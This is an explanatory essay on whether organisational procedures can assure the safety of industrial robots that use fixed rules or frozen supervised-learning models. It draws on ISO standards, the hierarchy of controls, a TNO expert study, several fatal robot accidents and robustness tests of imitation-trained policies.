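# Organisational and technical safety assurance for robots with fixed rules or supervised learning

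## The robots and the two kinds of safety assurance

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a jointed arm, that moves tools, parts or goods in a workplace. Many of these arms are heavy and fast enough to kill someone within reach, so the firms that build and use them need good reason to believe that people nearby will stay safe. Some of those reasons come from the machine itself, such as its speed, its fence and the switch that cuts the power when a gate opens. Others come from what people do around it, such as watching it work, approving changes to its software and following written rules for entry and repair.

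Many robots with fixed rules or supervised learning do not learn while they work. They run instructions that an engineer wrote, or a model that engineers trained beforehand and then left unchanged. Because of this, careful people and good procedures may be enough to assure safety, depending on what exactly stays fixed in the robot and what kind of confidence a procedure can give.

### One robot, two kinds of control

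A warehouse might use a robot arm to lift boxes from a pallet onto a conveyor. Under Part 1 of *Robotics* (2025), the industrial robot standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the arm alone counts only as partly completed machinery. People work beside a robot cell, which consists of the arm and its gripper, conveyor, camera and fence. A camera model finds the boxes and the arm follows programmed paths, so the cell uses both supervised learning and fixed rules.

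The arm runs on fixed rule-based control, meaning programmed instructions that stay the same until someone edits them. Its controller repeats a loop many times a second. It first reads the angle of each joint, the air pressure in the suction gripper and the state of the switch on the gate. It then applies the program, which might have a line such as "if the gripper holds a box and the conveyor is clear, go to the next stored point". It calculates the angle each joint must have at that point and divides the move into small steps. The motor drives compare the commanded angle with the measured one and adjust the current to close the difference, and then the loop begins again. If the arm does something odd, an engineer can in principle find the line of the program that caused it.

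Nobody could write such lines for recognising a box in a photograph, or not well, so the camera uses supervised learning: training a model on examples paired with the correct output. Engineers photograph some thousands of pallets, and people draw a rectangle round every box. The model is a function *f* with a very large number of adjustable parameters, θ. Training looks for parameters that make the average error small:

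L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(*f*θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ the hand-drawn rectangles that go with it, n the number of photographs, and ℓ a penalty that grows as the model's rectangles drift away from the drawn ones. A computer nudges every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers L, and does so over and over. The engineers have meanwhile kept some labelled photographs out of training, and they measure the model's errors on those. If the errors are small enough, they save the parameters and copy the file to the robot. From then on it is a frozen model, one whose parameters do not change while the robot is in use. (The word "supervised" refers to the labels. It does not mean that anyone is watching the robot.)

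*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), deals mainly with this kind of learning, which it describes as the predominant use of machine learning in autonomous systems at the time. Its method runs alongside development, from safety requirements through data, training and verification to installation. Much of the work is turning a safety need into something engineers can measure in the model's output. In its pedestrian example, a car must identify people near a crossing, so any rectangle the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest one that would contain the whole pedestrian. A picking robot would need a similar limit on the distance between a box's actual edge and where the model places it.

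Every pick uses both kinds of control. The model returns rectangles, each with a confidence score. Ordinary code then discards any rectangle that scores below, say, 0.8 or lies outside the pallet, converts the centre of the best one into the arm's coordinates, and shifts the stored path to that spot. The rule that leads from picture to motion stays fixed, so the same photograph will give the same rectangles next year as today, but the pictures keep changing. The model will still return a result when a torn carton, low sun through the loading door or a folded jacket on the pallet gives it an input that nobody labelled.

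Continued learning changes the model while the robot is in use, as when a camera model retrains every night on the day's failed picks. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, is defined by its feedback, which consists of rewards and penalties for what the robot does instead of labelled answers. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) points out that a robot learning this way has to perform undesirable actions as well as desirable ones, and so may break safety requirements while it learns. The paper adds that traditional assurance assumes a system is in its final form before anyone uses it, but a robot that picks up new tasks on the job never has a final form. A supervised model that keeps retraining also lacks one, whereas models trained by reinforcement in a simulator and large policies trained by imitation have one once their makers freeze them.

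The October 2025 draft of ISO's general standard for machines, *Safety of machinery* (2025), adds "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence to the reasons a machine may malfunction. However, the examples elsewhere in the draft are rates of false positives and false negatives above an acceptable limit, which a frozen model can also have.

### Assurance and protective measures

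That general standard is ISO 12100. Its 2010 edition, which Malaysia adopted unchanged as Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012), broadly defines a protective measure as any measure intended to reduce risk. Either the designer takes it (safe design, guards, warnings) or the user does (working procedures, supervision, permits to work). The 2025 draft replaces the term with "risk reduction measure", which means much the same.

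Assurance is the grounds people have for confidence that the safety measures are good enough. Hawkins and colleagues want those grounds set out as a safety case, "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. A sound fence lowers the risk even if nobody has inspected it, but without an inspection people have little reason to be confident in it. Eder and colleagues point out that a flawless machine may never enter service if its makers cannot show beforehand that it is flawless.

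Organisational assurance consists of reasons to believe a robot is safe that depend on people's assigned tasks, such as supervising, approving updates and following procedures. Technical assurance consists of reasons that depend on the machine's design and on safeguards that act without a person's decision. For example, "The arm cannot hit anyone in the aisle, because the fence stands beyond its reach" is a technical reason, while "The arm will not hit the cleaner, because the shift leader checks that the cell is empty before every restart" is an organisational one.

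Engineers can sometimes provide technical assurance without understanding the robot. In traditional installations, as Eder and colleagues describe them, engineers keep people and robot apart and then demonstrate that the separation works, which is usually much easier than demonstrating that the robot's own technology is safe. If a fence works well, the safety of people outside it hardly depends on how often the camera model mistakes a jacket for a box. Hawkins and colleagues similarly say that a model may need less assurance where a component that does not use machine learning provides a backup. They also let a human overseer count as part of the system, provided the analysis accounts for human failings such as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

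### Four hard cases

Many devices combine hardware with human action. A useful test is whether the risk would still fall if nobody decided to do anything at the moment of danger.

An emergency stop needs both technical and organisational assurance. ISO 12100 describes it as a function that a single human action sets off, and classes it as a "complementary" protective measure, one that is neither safe design, nor a safeguard, nor information. The stop command has to hold until someone resets it at the same place, and the reset may permit a restart but must not cause one. An engineer can therefore give technical grounds for the claim that pressing the button stops the arm. A trapped worker also depends on somebody seeing the danger, reaching the button and pressing it in time, and the claim that this will happen has only organisational grounds.

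A hold-to-run enabling switch reverses the default. Standards Malaysia lists two related devices. A hold-to-run control starts a motion and keeps it going only while someone actuates it, and an enabling device is an additional switch that permits motion only while someone holds it. A technician programming the picking arm from inside the fence carries a switch of this sort. If she faints, trips or drops it, the arm stops, and nobody has decided anything. That much is technical. But the switch responds to her grip and to nothing else, so it does little for a colleague who walks up behind the arm while she is looking the other way. His safety depends on her attention, or on a rule that keeps him out. (ISO 12100 is explicit about the same limit in two-hand controls, which protect only the person using them.)

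A fence may also have a gate whose key someone holds under a permit. The fence alone protects passers-by at all times, but once a technician goes in with the key, her safety depends on what the gate does when it opens. An interlocking guard sends a stop command on opening and prevents dangerous motion until it closes again, so her protection is still technical while the gate is open. If the gate closes behind her and a colleague presses start, her protection is no longer technical unless a sensor detects her inside. If the gate has only a padlock, her safety depends from the start on whether the person who signed the permit had actually stopped the robot first.

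An alarm that requires a person to respond is the easiest to classify. ISO 12100 classes sirens and flashing lights, along with signs and handbooks, as information for the user. These signals must come before the dangerous event, be unambiguous and stand out from other signals. ISO 12100 also warns that too many of them can lead people to disable them. If the picking cell sounds a horn when the gripper loses suction and nobody responds, the box falls. If the controller lowers the box by itself while the horn sounds, the horn only informs people, and confidence in the cell's safety rests on the controller.

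A single device can therefore support both kinds of assurance, so each claim has to be classified separately for each person. The distinction is also partly a matter of degree. As Bach, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, remarked in Safety+Health's *The Hierarchy of Controls*, even engineered protections differ in how much they require people to do, from changing filters and carrying out inspections to flipping switches, and the more they require, the more the assurance depends on trust.

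### Safety functions and performance levels

A safety function is a machine function whose failure can immediately increase the risk. For industrial robots, ISO includes the emergency stop, the protective stop, the enabling function and the monitoring of speed limits. In the picking cell, stopping the robot when the gate opens is a safety function, carried out by the gate switch, the logic that reads it and the contactors that cut power to the motors. Finding boxes is not a safety function as long as the fence protects people. If the fence were removed and the cell relied on the camera to stop the arm when a person came near, the model's failures would immediately increase the risk. Detecting people would then be a safety function, and the model would be part of it.

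ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, grades each safety function with a performance level from a to e. IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, defines a performance level as a discrete level that specifies the ability of those parts to perform a safety function under foreseeable conditions. The levels are based on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour, which DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e*, a German guide to the 2015 edition of the standard, charts as follows.

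| Performance level | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

Level d means a chance of dangerous failure between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. A year of round-the-clock running has 8,760 hours, so a gate interlock at the weak end of level d has a chance of just under 0.9% of failing dangerously in a year, and one at the strong end just under 0.09%. Across a thousand such cells, there would be roughly one to nine dangerous failures a year. A dangerous failure means that the stop would not work when needed, but an injury could follow only if someone opened the gate before anyone noticed the fault.

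The grade also depends on more than the hourly figure. DGUV describes the standard as a balancing act between failure probabilities and older, fixed requirements on how engineers build the circuit. The grade covers only the hardware. For example, an emergency stop can have a level d circuit from the button to the motor power, but the grade does not cover the person who has to press the button.

### Why procedures rank low

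ISO 12100 sets out the order in which designers should reduce risk, and European law imposes the same order on manufacturers. Designers start with inherently safe design, such as a lighter arm, a lower speed or a gap too narrow for a hand. Only this step can eliminate a hazard, and it can reduce the hazards that remain. For example, halving the arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. Where design cannot do enough, they add safeguards such as fences, interlocks and light curtains, and complementary measures such as the emergency stop. They then describe the remaining danger, called the residual risk, in the information for use, which includes operating procedures, training requirements and warnings. This information may not replace safe design or safeguards. The user's own measures, such as supervision and permits, come last.

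The reason given is that features built into the machine are likely to keep working, whereas, in the wording that Standards Malaysia reproduces, "even well-designed safeguarding can fail or be violated" and people may not follow the information they get. Another clause concerns organisational assurance more directly. When a protective measure consists of work organisation, correct behaviour, attention, skill or training, the designer must allow for its "relatively low reliability" compared with proven technical measures. The 2025 ISO draft keeps the three steps, the reason and the clause about low reliability.

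Occupational safety reached a similar order for workplace hazards in general. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, ranks five kinds of action from most to least effective:

1. elimination, which removes the hazard (in the picking cell, a layout that leaves nobody any reason to go near the arm)
2. substitution, which replaces it with something safer (a weaker, slower arm)
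3. engineering controls, which keep it away from people (the fence and its interlock)
4. administrative controls, which change how people work (training, job rotation, limits on who may enter)
5. personal protective equipment, such as hard hats and safety glasses

The gate with the permit falls into two categories here, since CDC counts a protective barrier as an engineering control and limiting access to machinery as an administrative one. CDC's reason for the ranking is close to ISO's but emphasises effort. The top three kinds of action work "without significant human interaction", while administrative controls and protective equipment need continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. A fence normally stays effective from one day to the next, but someone has to repeat the check before every restart, even at the end of a night shift with the conveyor backed up.

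Although both rankings place procedures low, CDC says administrative controls can be effective and are useful while an employer is still installing something better. ISO 12100 requires the information for use to include operating procedures wherever risk remains, which in practice means nearly every machine. Both rankings are based on accumulated experience, and neither includes a figure for how often people skip a procedure or carry it out incorrectly. A designer can therefore look up an estimated failure rate for the interlock on the gate but not for the permit that goes with the interlock's key.

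## The argument that procedures are enough

Procedures can be sufficient even if they rank low in ISO 12100 and the CDC hierarchy. Those rankings cover machines and workplaces of every kind, and a robot that cannot change itself might be an easier case than most. If people know beforehand what it will do, working carefully around it could make up for a good deal of missing safety hardware.

Many people think the trouble starts with learning. An essay on Robohub, a robotics website, discusses why engineers do not apply to newer AI systems the methods that prove train brakes and autopilots safe, and names learning as the key problem. Manufacturers take much the same view in *Industry calls on the EU legislators to respect NLF principles* (2023), a statement on the EU's AI Act that recommends renaming one of the Act's product categories so that it covers only products with "evolving behaviour".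 On this view, ordinary care should be enough for a robot with fixed rules or a frozen model, because it is an ordinary machine.

### Four premises

Nobody seems to have published a complete argument from "the robot does not change" to "procedures are enough". The following is a reconstruction, in as strong a form as the facts about such robots allow:

1. Review and testing before use show how the robot will behave.
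2. That behaviour changes only through an approved update, and approval catches harmful changes.
3. A supervisor can recognise danger and stop the robot in time.
4. People follow the procedures, also during faults and repairs.

If all this holds, the robot on the warehouse floor is the same one that people examined, a supervisor deals with whatever the examination missed, and written rules protect anyone who has to approach the arm to clean the gripper or free a carton.

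The testing premise has support. With a frozen camera model, engineers can repeat a test, reproduce a failure and compare two versions on the same pictures. *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence* (Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues, 2021) describes an aluminium die-casting plant where a decision tree checks the sensors, network and hardware for faults and triggers a safe stop when it finds one. People can interpret the tree, and it does not learn in service. Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues, who work for German occupational safety bodies, therefore think engineers can verify it with recognised methods for software quality. They are less confident about more complex models, which can be hard to verify even when frozen.

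The premise that behaviour changes only when the software is updated needs careful wording, because a frozen model still receives new images. If the warehouse switches to shiny black cartons, the arm may do something new even though nobody has changed the software. The argument is strongest if "behaviour" means the rules and parameters, but testing must then cover the black cartons.

The supervision premise covers the part of an emergency stop that its circuit cannot, which is someone pressing the button in time.

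The rest of the argument also depends on people following procedures, because approving updates and watching the arm are assigned tasks, usually set out in a written procedure. A short-staffed night shift can weaken the approval, the watching and the entry rules at once, so a firm should not count them as three independent layers of protection.

Orgalim (2019), which represents Europe's technology industries, came fairly close to the first three premises in its comments on the Machinery Directive, the EU's law on the safety of new machines. It said that most industrial AI at the time used supervised learning, and gave the example of a robot that picks packages of a certain colour or size from a basket. According to Orgalim, learning ends before the machine goes into service, a human operator must confirm any software update, and machines in unstructured surroundings work under "strict human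 supervision". It did not argue that people follow procedures when something breaks.

Orgalim was not consistent about learning, though. Elsewhere in the same comments, it says a manufacturer may let a machine adopt new patterns in operation, for instance to find the best temperature in a gas turbine, on the grounds that this cannot change the machine's intended use. An unchanged intended use is a much weaker guarantee than fixed behaviour, because a robot arm can break someone's ribs while doing the job its maker intended.

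Orgalim relied on technical safeguards as well as people. It pointed to physical limits, control software that shuts down when a dangerous fault develops, and robots that stop at a safe distance from an obstacle. It wanted to show that the directive needed no revision, and most industry associations agreed, according to EVOLIS's *Draft table for comments* (2020). Orgalim also stated that its industries had sold machines with AI for many years "without any negative impact on the safety of users", but it gave no figures.

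### What continued learning does to the argument

Continued learning breaks the update premise. Suppose the camera model retrains every night. If an engineer approves the parameters on Monday morning, the arm is running on different ones by Tuesday, and by Friday it is on its fourth unreviewed version. The testing premise also fails, because Monday's test results do not describe Friday's model. Mattiuzzo and colleagues note that continued learning also changes how engineers find faults: they used to trace software failures to programming mistakes, but a system that keeps learning can also fail because it has taught itself a bad strategy.

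The argument could still hold if a firm held back each night's model until someone had approved it. The robot's model would then stay fixed throughout the working day, but someone would have to approve a new one every morning, and they might not still be doing that properly after three hundred mornings. Mattiuzzo and colleagues would want a check after each optimisation step that the limits set in the risk assessment still hold. A computer could run this check automatically, but the assurance would then be partly technical.

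Freezing a robot's model removes one way the argument can fail, but does not by itself show that procedures are enough. The firm still has to show that its tests covered enough situations, that the person who approves updates can recognise a bad one, and that the supervisor reacts quickly enough.

### A strong and a weak conclusion

The claim that procedures are enough has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that people may work within reach of the robot with organisational assurance alone. The weak version is that procedures can control a defined part of the risk, while safe design and safeguards control the rest.

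The strong conclusion needs all four premises to hold nearly all the time, since nothing stands behind them. A rough formula shows how they combine:

h = r × e × (1 − s)

Here r is the number of dangerous movements the robot makes per hour, e is the share of those movements that happen while somebody is within reach, s is the share of these that the supervisor stops in time, and h is the number per hour that happen within somebody's reach and are not stopped in time. Testing and update approval are meant to keep r low, entry rules to keep e low, and supervision to keep s high.

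The premise about following procedures has to include faults and repairs explicitly, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the arm makes one dangerous movement in a thousand hours, someone is within reach for 1% of them, and the supervisor stops nine out of ten. Then h is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a million per hour, which is about once in 114 years of continuous running. If a carton jams and the supervisor climbs in to free it with the power on, she is within reach the whole time and nobody is at the stop button, so e is 1, s is 0 and h is one in a thousand per hour. An hour of this adds as much risk as a thousand ordinary hours, or about six weeks of continuous running. The real ratio could well be higher, because a jammed robot may be in a state that nobody tested, which would also raise r.

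The weak conclusion depends on fewer premises. Suppose the fence and interlocked gate protect everyone outside the picking cell, and a procedure covers only the technicians who go in to clear jams. The procedure is lockout, which requires them to isolate the machine from its energy sources and lock it off before anyone works on it. The firm still needs the technicians to do this every time, but it no longer needs to know how the camera model would have responded to a crumpled carton, because the arm has no power and can't move. Of the four premises, only the one about following procedures is still needed, and it applies to a few trained people doing one task.

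To define a procedure's part of the risk, the firm has to state which hazard the procedure covers, who carries it out, and what protects people if someone skips it. A statement such as "Staff will take care near the robot" specifies none of these.

Few people would defend the strong conclusion in writing, and Orgalim did not, but a firm can still end up depending on it. A technician working behind a padlocked gate depends on it if her only evidence that the robot is off is a colleague's signature.

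### When the robot's behaviour matters less

If nobody can be near the robot while it moves, e is zero and the formula gives zero whatever the value of r. Mattiuzzo and colleagues cite an ISO report's example of a laser cutter that cuts parts from sheet metal and lifts them out with 2,500 suction cups and 180 pins. When a part sticks, the machine tries other ways of pressing it free, and machine learning improves its choice among them. Guards keep people away from the cutting table and the place where the parts come out, so Mattiuzzo and colleagues put the cutter in the category of machines whose learned behaviour has no implications for safety.

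However, they require the risk assessment to include how often people will go through the guards to clear parts that the machine failed to remove, and the learned strategy must not raise that frequency above the assumed one. The picking cell would need the same condition. If its camera model gets worse at finding the edges of boxes, the robot will drop more of them, and each dropped box gives someone a reason to open the gate. The fence stops the robot's errors from injuring people directly, but those errors can still lead to injuries by making people go in more often.

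Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, make the general case for separating safety from the AI. They describe a plant whose safety function is independent of its control system, as in some nuclear power stations. If engineers add AI to the control system, its mistakes may trigger the safety function more often, which is a reliability problem and reduces production. It becomes a safety problem only if the AI can interfere with the safety function, so the engineers have to show that it cannot. Because their safety argument treats the AI as a black box, Winther and Fredriksen would even let it keep learning in service. They exclude human interaction with the AI from their analysis, so they do not consider what workers do when the safety function keeps stopping the line.

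All this makes the argument somewhat less appealing. A frozen robot can be dangerous without an independent safeguard, which can make even a robot that keeps learning acceptably safe. ISO (2021), a technical report on machine learning in machinery, likewise defines its scope by limits. It covers machine learning designed to act within specific limits and excludes machine learning designed to exceed them with unpredictable effects. It also excludes AI in the safety system itself, such as in a safety sensor.

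### What the TNO experts thought

The Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment asked TNO, a Dutch research organisation, which health and safety requirements the Machinery Directive should contain for machines with machine learning. Steijn, Janssens and colleagues (2018) reported the answer in *Essential H&S Requirements for Industrial Machines Equipped with Machine Learning*. They dealt mainly with machines that keep learning in operation, because they expected the new risks to come from machines that change their actions in the workplace. They largely left out robots trained only during the design phase, and so assumed the intuition behind the argument that procedures are enough without testing it.

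The report argues that supervised learning can be checked because people take a direct part in it, supplying the examples and the correct outputs, and can test what the machine has learned. In unsupervised learning, the machine looks for patterns in the data without human guidance. Labels do give engineers correct answers to score the model against, but they do not stop it from retraining in use. The report comes closer to making the case for frozen models when it observes that a traditional machine gives the same output for the same input unless something is wrong with it, whereas a machine that departs from its original programming may not.

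One of the report's examples also applies to frozen models. A welding robot might learn that welding carries little risk because its data contain no accidents, when in fact there were none because the workers had always followed the procedure and put on their goggles first. The robot might then start to weld before they are ready. Freezing the model would only preserve this mistake.

The team read the literature and interviewed twelve of the 32 people it invited, nine scientists and three practitioners, for 60 to 90 minutes each. It also drew on a 90-minute workshop in May 2018 about robots that work alongside people. Thirty-two people attended, including two project members, and discussed questions in groups of six, such as what would make this kind of cooperation inherently safe. The team then drafted nine requirements. Six TNO experts discussed the draft in two internal sessions and scored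 each requirement from 0 (not important) to 3 (very important), so a requirement could score at most 18 in total.

| Draft requirement | Total score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Respond adequately to people | 14 | Kept, without its list of examples |
| Tell users what the machine will do and why | 14 | Kept, with "why" replaced by the information behind the action |
| Do not use the machine where it must assess injury or damage | 14 | Became a ban on such decisions and assessments by the machine |
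| Show no new behaviour beyond the defined task and surroundings | 14 | Kept, as a limit on task and movement space |
| Tell supervised from unsupervised learning apart | 3 | Replaced by a duty to make wrong decisions correctable |
| Make actions traceable | 10 | Kept |
| Log decisions | 15 | Kept |
| Register the research design publicly beforehand | 6 (two experts gave no score) | Dropped |
| Have an emergency stop | 16 | Dropped, because the directive already required one |

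The score of 3 is strikingly low, given how heavily the argument relies on the kind of learning. Four experts gave the requirement 0, one gave it 1 and one gave it 2. They thought a machine could show users which part of its analysis came from supervised learning, but that users would gain nothing from knowing. To correct an error, people need to find the part of the algorithm where it arose, and a log of decisions would help them do that. The score suggests that people standing next to a robot would learn very little about the danger from being told that it uses supervised learning. It does not show that supervised models are as hard to check as unsupervised ones, because the experts were judging a message to users.

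The same six people also scored four requirements already in the directive. All six gave a 3 to the requirement that human errors during operation must not lead to hazardous situations. This fits badly with the strong conclusion, under which a human error alone may be enough to cause an injury.

The seven requirements on the final list all concern the machine, partly because the ministry asked about a law for manufacturers, and such a law can hardly regulate how a warehouse runs its shifts. Several of the requirements would help people supervise and correct the robot, but Steijn and colleagues turned to built-in limits for its movements. A traditional robot that repeats one movement uses only a small part of the space it could reach, while a learning robot might use any of it. Steijn and colleagues therefore propose restricting the space in which the robot may try new actions and adjusting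 the area closed to people to match. They add that a machine should ideally go to a safe state by itself after an error. A rule, which they call an "additional barrier", could then allow only an authorised person, such as the maintenance engineer, to release it. This would put the weak conclusion into practice, because the machine would stop without a human decision and the procedure would govern only the restart.

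The panel had only six members, all of whom worked for the organisation that had written the draft. Their listed specialisms include neural networks, cybersecurity and psychometrics, but not machine guarding or accident investigation. One expert could move a total by up to three points, so the difference between 14 and 16 means little. The low score for telling the two kinds of learning apart is more robust, because it would still have tied for last place if one of the four experts who gave it 0 had given it 3. The panel scored importance, and neither its scores nor the interviews measured how many injuries any requirement would prevent.

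Jansen, Steijn and colleagues (2020) presented the work at a conference in *Essential Health & Safety Requirements For Industrial Machines Equipped With Machine Learning*. They counted nine potential requirements, as in the 2018 draft, although the final 2018 list had seven. They believed these would ensure the "safe design" of many future applications of machine learning. Interviews, a workshop and expert discussions give that belief only limited support, since the requirements were not tried on any machine.

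## Whether testing before use shows how the robot will behave

The first premise of the argument for procedures was that review and testing before use show how the robot will behave. If nobody edits the robot, a test result from March still applies to the same rules and parameters in October. But a technician approaching the arm in October needs to know what it is about to do, and she may not be able to predict that from the test result, because an unchanging robot is not necessarily deterministic, and a deterministic one is not necessarily predictable.

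A robot is unchanging if its rules and parameters stay the same. It is deterministic if the same inputs and internal state always produce the same movement. It is predictable to someone nearby if that person can tell what it will do next from what they see and know. Some frozen models for robot arms start each calculation with new random numbers, so the arm may move differently each time even though the model never changes. A deterministic arm can still surprise anyone who cannot see its inputs. In the picking cell, the next movement may depend on the air pressure in the gripper, a signal from the conveyor and a count of boxes in the controller's memory, but the technician at the fence sees only that the arm is still.

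### Correct programs that surprise people

An arm that stands still may be off, broken or waiting. Suppose a palletiser, a robot that stacks goods on pallets, is programmed to grip whatever blocks the light beam at its pick-up point. Until something blocks the beam, the arm waits with its motors powered. A person who steps into the beam also triggers the arm, which then moves as programmed.

A robot palletiser killed a machine operator at a fertiliser factory in Western Australia. According to *Worker fatally injured by a robot palletiser* (2013), an alert from the state's safety regulator, WorkSafe, the operator was inside the fence when he inadvertently activated a light sensor, and the arm trapped him against the steel rollers of the pick-up station. The alert lists no programming error, but it does note that the power was still on, that someone had added a gate without guarding after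 the robot went into service, and that people could squeeze through a gap in the fence. More testing of the program would probably have confirmed that the arm goes to the station when the sensor responds.

Sensor faults make robots wait when nobody intended them to. In December 2015, the raised forks of a driverless forklift came down on a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water bottling plant and killed him. *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) reports that plastic strips torn from pallet wrapping often obstructed the sensors of these vehicles. Whatever made the forks move that day, a vehicle stopped by a strip of plastic looks much like one that is switched off, and removing the plastic can let it start moving again.

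Workers also reach into machines to find out what state the machines are in. Shizuoka Labour Bureau's *死亡災害発生状況* (2026), a Japanese list of fatal workplace accidents, records that in June 2025 an agency worker leaned in between a transfer robot and a welding jig to check the equipment. The robot pinned the worker against the jig, and the worker died the following January. The entry doesn't explain why the robot moved, so it may have malfunctioned or followed its program correctly.

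The number of signal combinations grows too quickly for engineers to test them all in practice. A cell with 20 on/off signals has 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, which would take 12 days to test at one per second. The order of events matters too, because the controller's response can depend on what it was doing before. Testing every pair of successive combinations at the same rate would take about 35,000 years. Good engineers rule out most of these by reasoning and test a selection of the rest, but the selection includes only cases they thought of.

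*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why engineers learn less from selective tests of software than from selective tests of a beam or a bolt. A shelf that holds 200 kg will also hold 100 kg, so one test with a heavy load covers all lighter loads. Software lacks this continuity because it fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events. Passing a test with 19 signals on doesn't show that it will work with 18.

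### The death in Goseong

On the evening of 7 November 2023, an industrial robot killed a man in his 40s at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. The robot lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets. The man, who worked for a robotics company, was checking its sensor when it pressed him against the conveyor. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023), relying on the Yonhap news agency, reported that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from the boxes. Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* and The Telegraph's *Man crushed to death by robot* (2023) gave the same account. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, lists the death as incident 599.

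The police soon contradicted this. CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) quotes the head of investigations at the local police station, who denied that it was an advanced robot with artificial intelligence and said it simply picked up boxes and put them on pallets. A second, unnamed officer said security footage showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, which had likely triggered it. He called it "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, another version of the same agency report, adds that early evidence pointed more to human error than to a problem with the machine.

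The best evidence therefore suggests that the robot used no learned model, but the police were still investigating and neither officer explained how the sensor recognised boxes. Even the version in the headlines would not imply a learned model, since a simple light beam responds to a man and a box alike. On the police account, the sensor correctly detected a box, but the robot apparently had no effective check on whether a person was holding the box.

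### Frozen models and unfamiliar pictures

A programmer can read the rule "if something blocks the light beam" and ask what else might block it. A frozen camera model has no such rule to read, so engineers rely more on testing it with pictures, and the results apply to pictures like the ones they used.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations engineers trained and tested a model on and those it meets in use. Suppose the pictures fall into kinds, numbered k, and the model gets a share e(k) of each kind wrong. If P(k) is the share of each kind in the test and Q(k) its share in the warehouse, then

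error in the test = Σ P(k) e(k)

error in use = Σ Q(k) e(k)

Freezing the model keeps e(k) steady as long as the pictures within each kind stay alike, but Q(k) can still change. Suppose a model misplaces 1% of brown cartons and 30% of shiny black ones. If black cartons make up 2% of the test pictures, the test error is about 1.6%, which might well pass. If a new customer then raises their share to 40%, the error in use is 12.6%, even though the model's parameters haven't changed. If the test contained no black cartons, its result would be the same even if the model misplaced every one of them.

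The confidence score helps less than its name suggests. A model that has to choose between labels commonly computes a number z for each label and turns these numbers into scores that add up to 1:

score(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

If "box" gets 6 and "person" gets 1, the score for "box" is 0.993. That score compares the two labels with each other and does not measure how closely the picture resembles the training data. A crouching man in a brown jacket could therefore score 0.993 as a box if his colour and outline raised the number for "box". A rule that discards every result below 0.8 removes only the low-scoring errors, so it would still accept this one.

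Engineers also cannot find such errors by reading the parameters. A single parameter, such as 0.0312, means nothing by itself because it contributes a little to the output for almost every picture. With enough patience, an engineer could work through the whole calculation by hand and get exactly the robot's result, but only for a picture she already had. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, far smaller than a robot's camera produces, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. Nearly all of these are noise that no warehouse will ever produce, but nobody can list the rest.

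### Robots trained by imitation

The picking cell's model only finds boxes, but in many recent general-purpose robots a trained model also produces the movement. Engineers call such a model a policy, a function from what the robot senses to what it does next. They often train it by imitation, recording the pictures, the joint angles and a person's commands while that person steers a robot through a task, usually by remote control. Training reduces the same average error L(θ) as for the camera model, with the recorded sensor data as xᵢ and the person's command as yᵢ. This is supervised learning, and a policy frozen before use fits the argument for procedures as well as the box-finder does.

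Imitation adds a difficulty because a policy's mistakes affect its later pictures, whereas the box-finder's do not. A small mistake moves the arm to a slightly different position, and the next picture comes from there, so small mistakes can carry the arm into positions that no demonstrator visited. The learned movement can also differ from the demonstration even when everything goes well. Eder and colleagues cite a robot that learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstration but moved its hand quite differently, because its hand and grip were different from the human's. They warn that a safety assessment of the demonstrated movement may therefore not hold for the learned one.

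*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such policies cope with changed surroundings, using ten openly available models on simulated tasks such as picking up a can of soup. All ten take in pictures and a written instruction and return movements, though some had further training besides imitation, such as reinforcement learning. The study first measured success on the usual version of the tasks and then changed one thing at a time. The results are success rates in percent for four of the models, with averages for all ten.

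| Model | Nothing changed | Camera view | Starting pose of the arm | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 |
| Average of all ten | 90.6 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 61.0 | 67.5 |

Scores on the ordinary test barely predicted scores under changed conditions. UniVLA scored ten points higher than π0-fast with nothing changed, but sixty points lower with a different camera view. A supervisor would probably also misjudge which changes matter. On average, changing the camera view lowered scores far more than changing the lighting, but a person is more likely to see a problem in dim light than in a camera bracket that a cleaner has knocked sideways.

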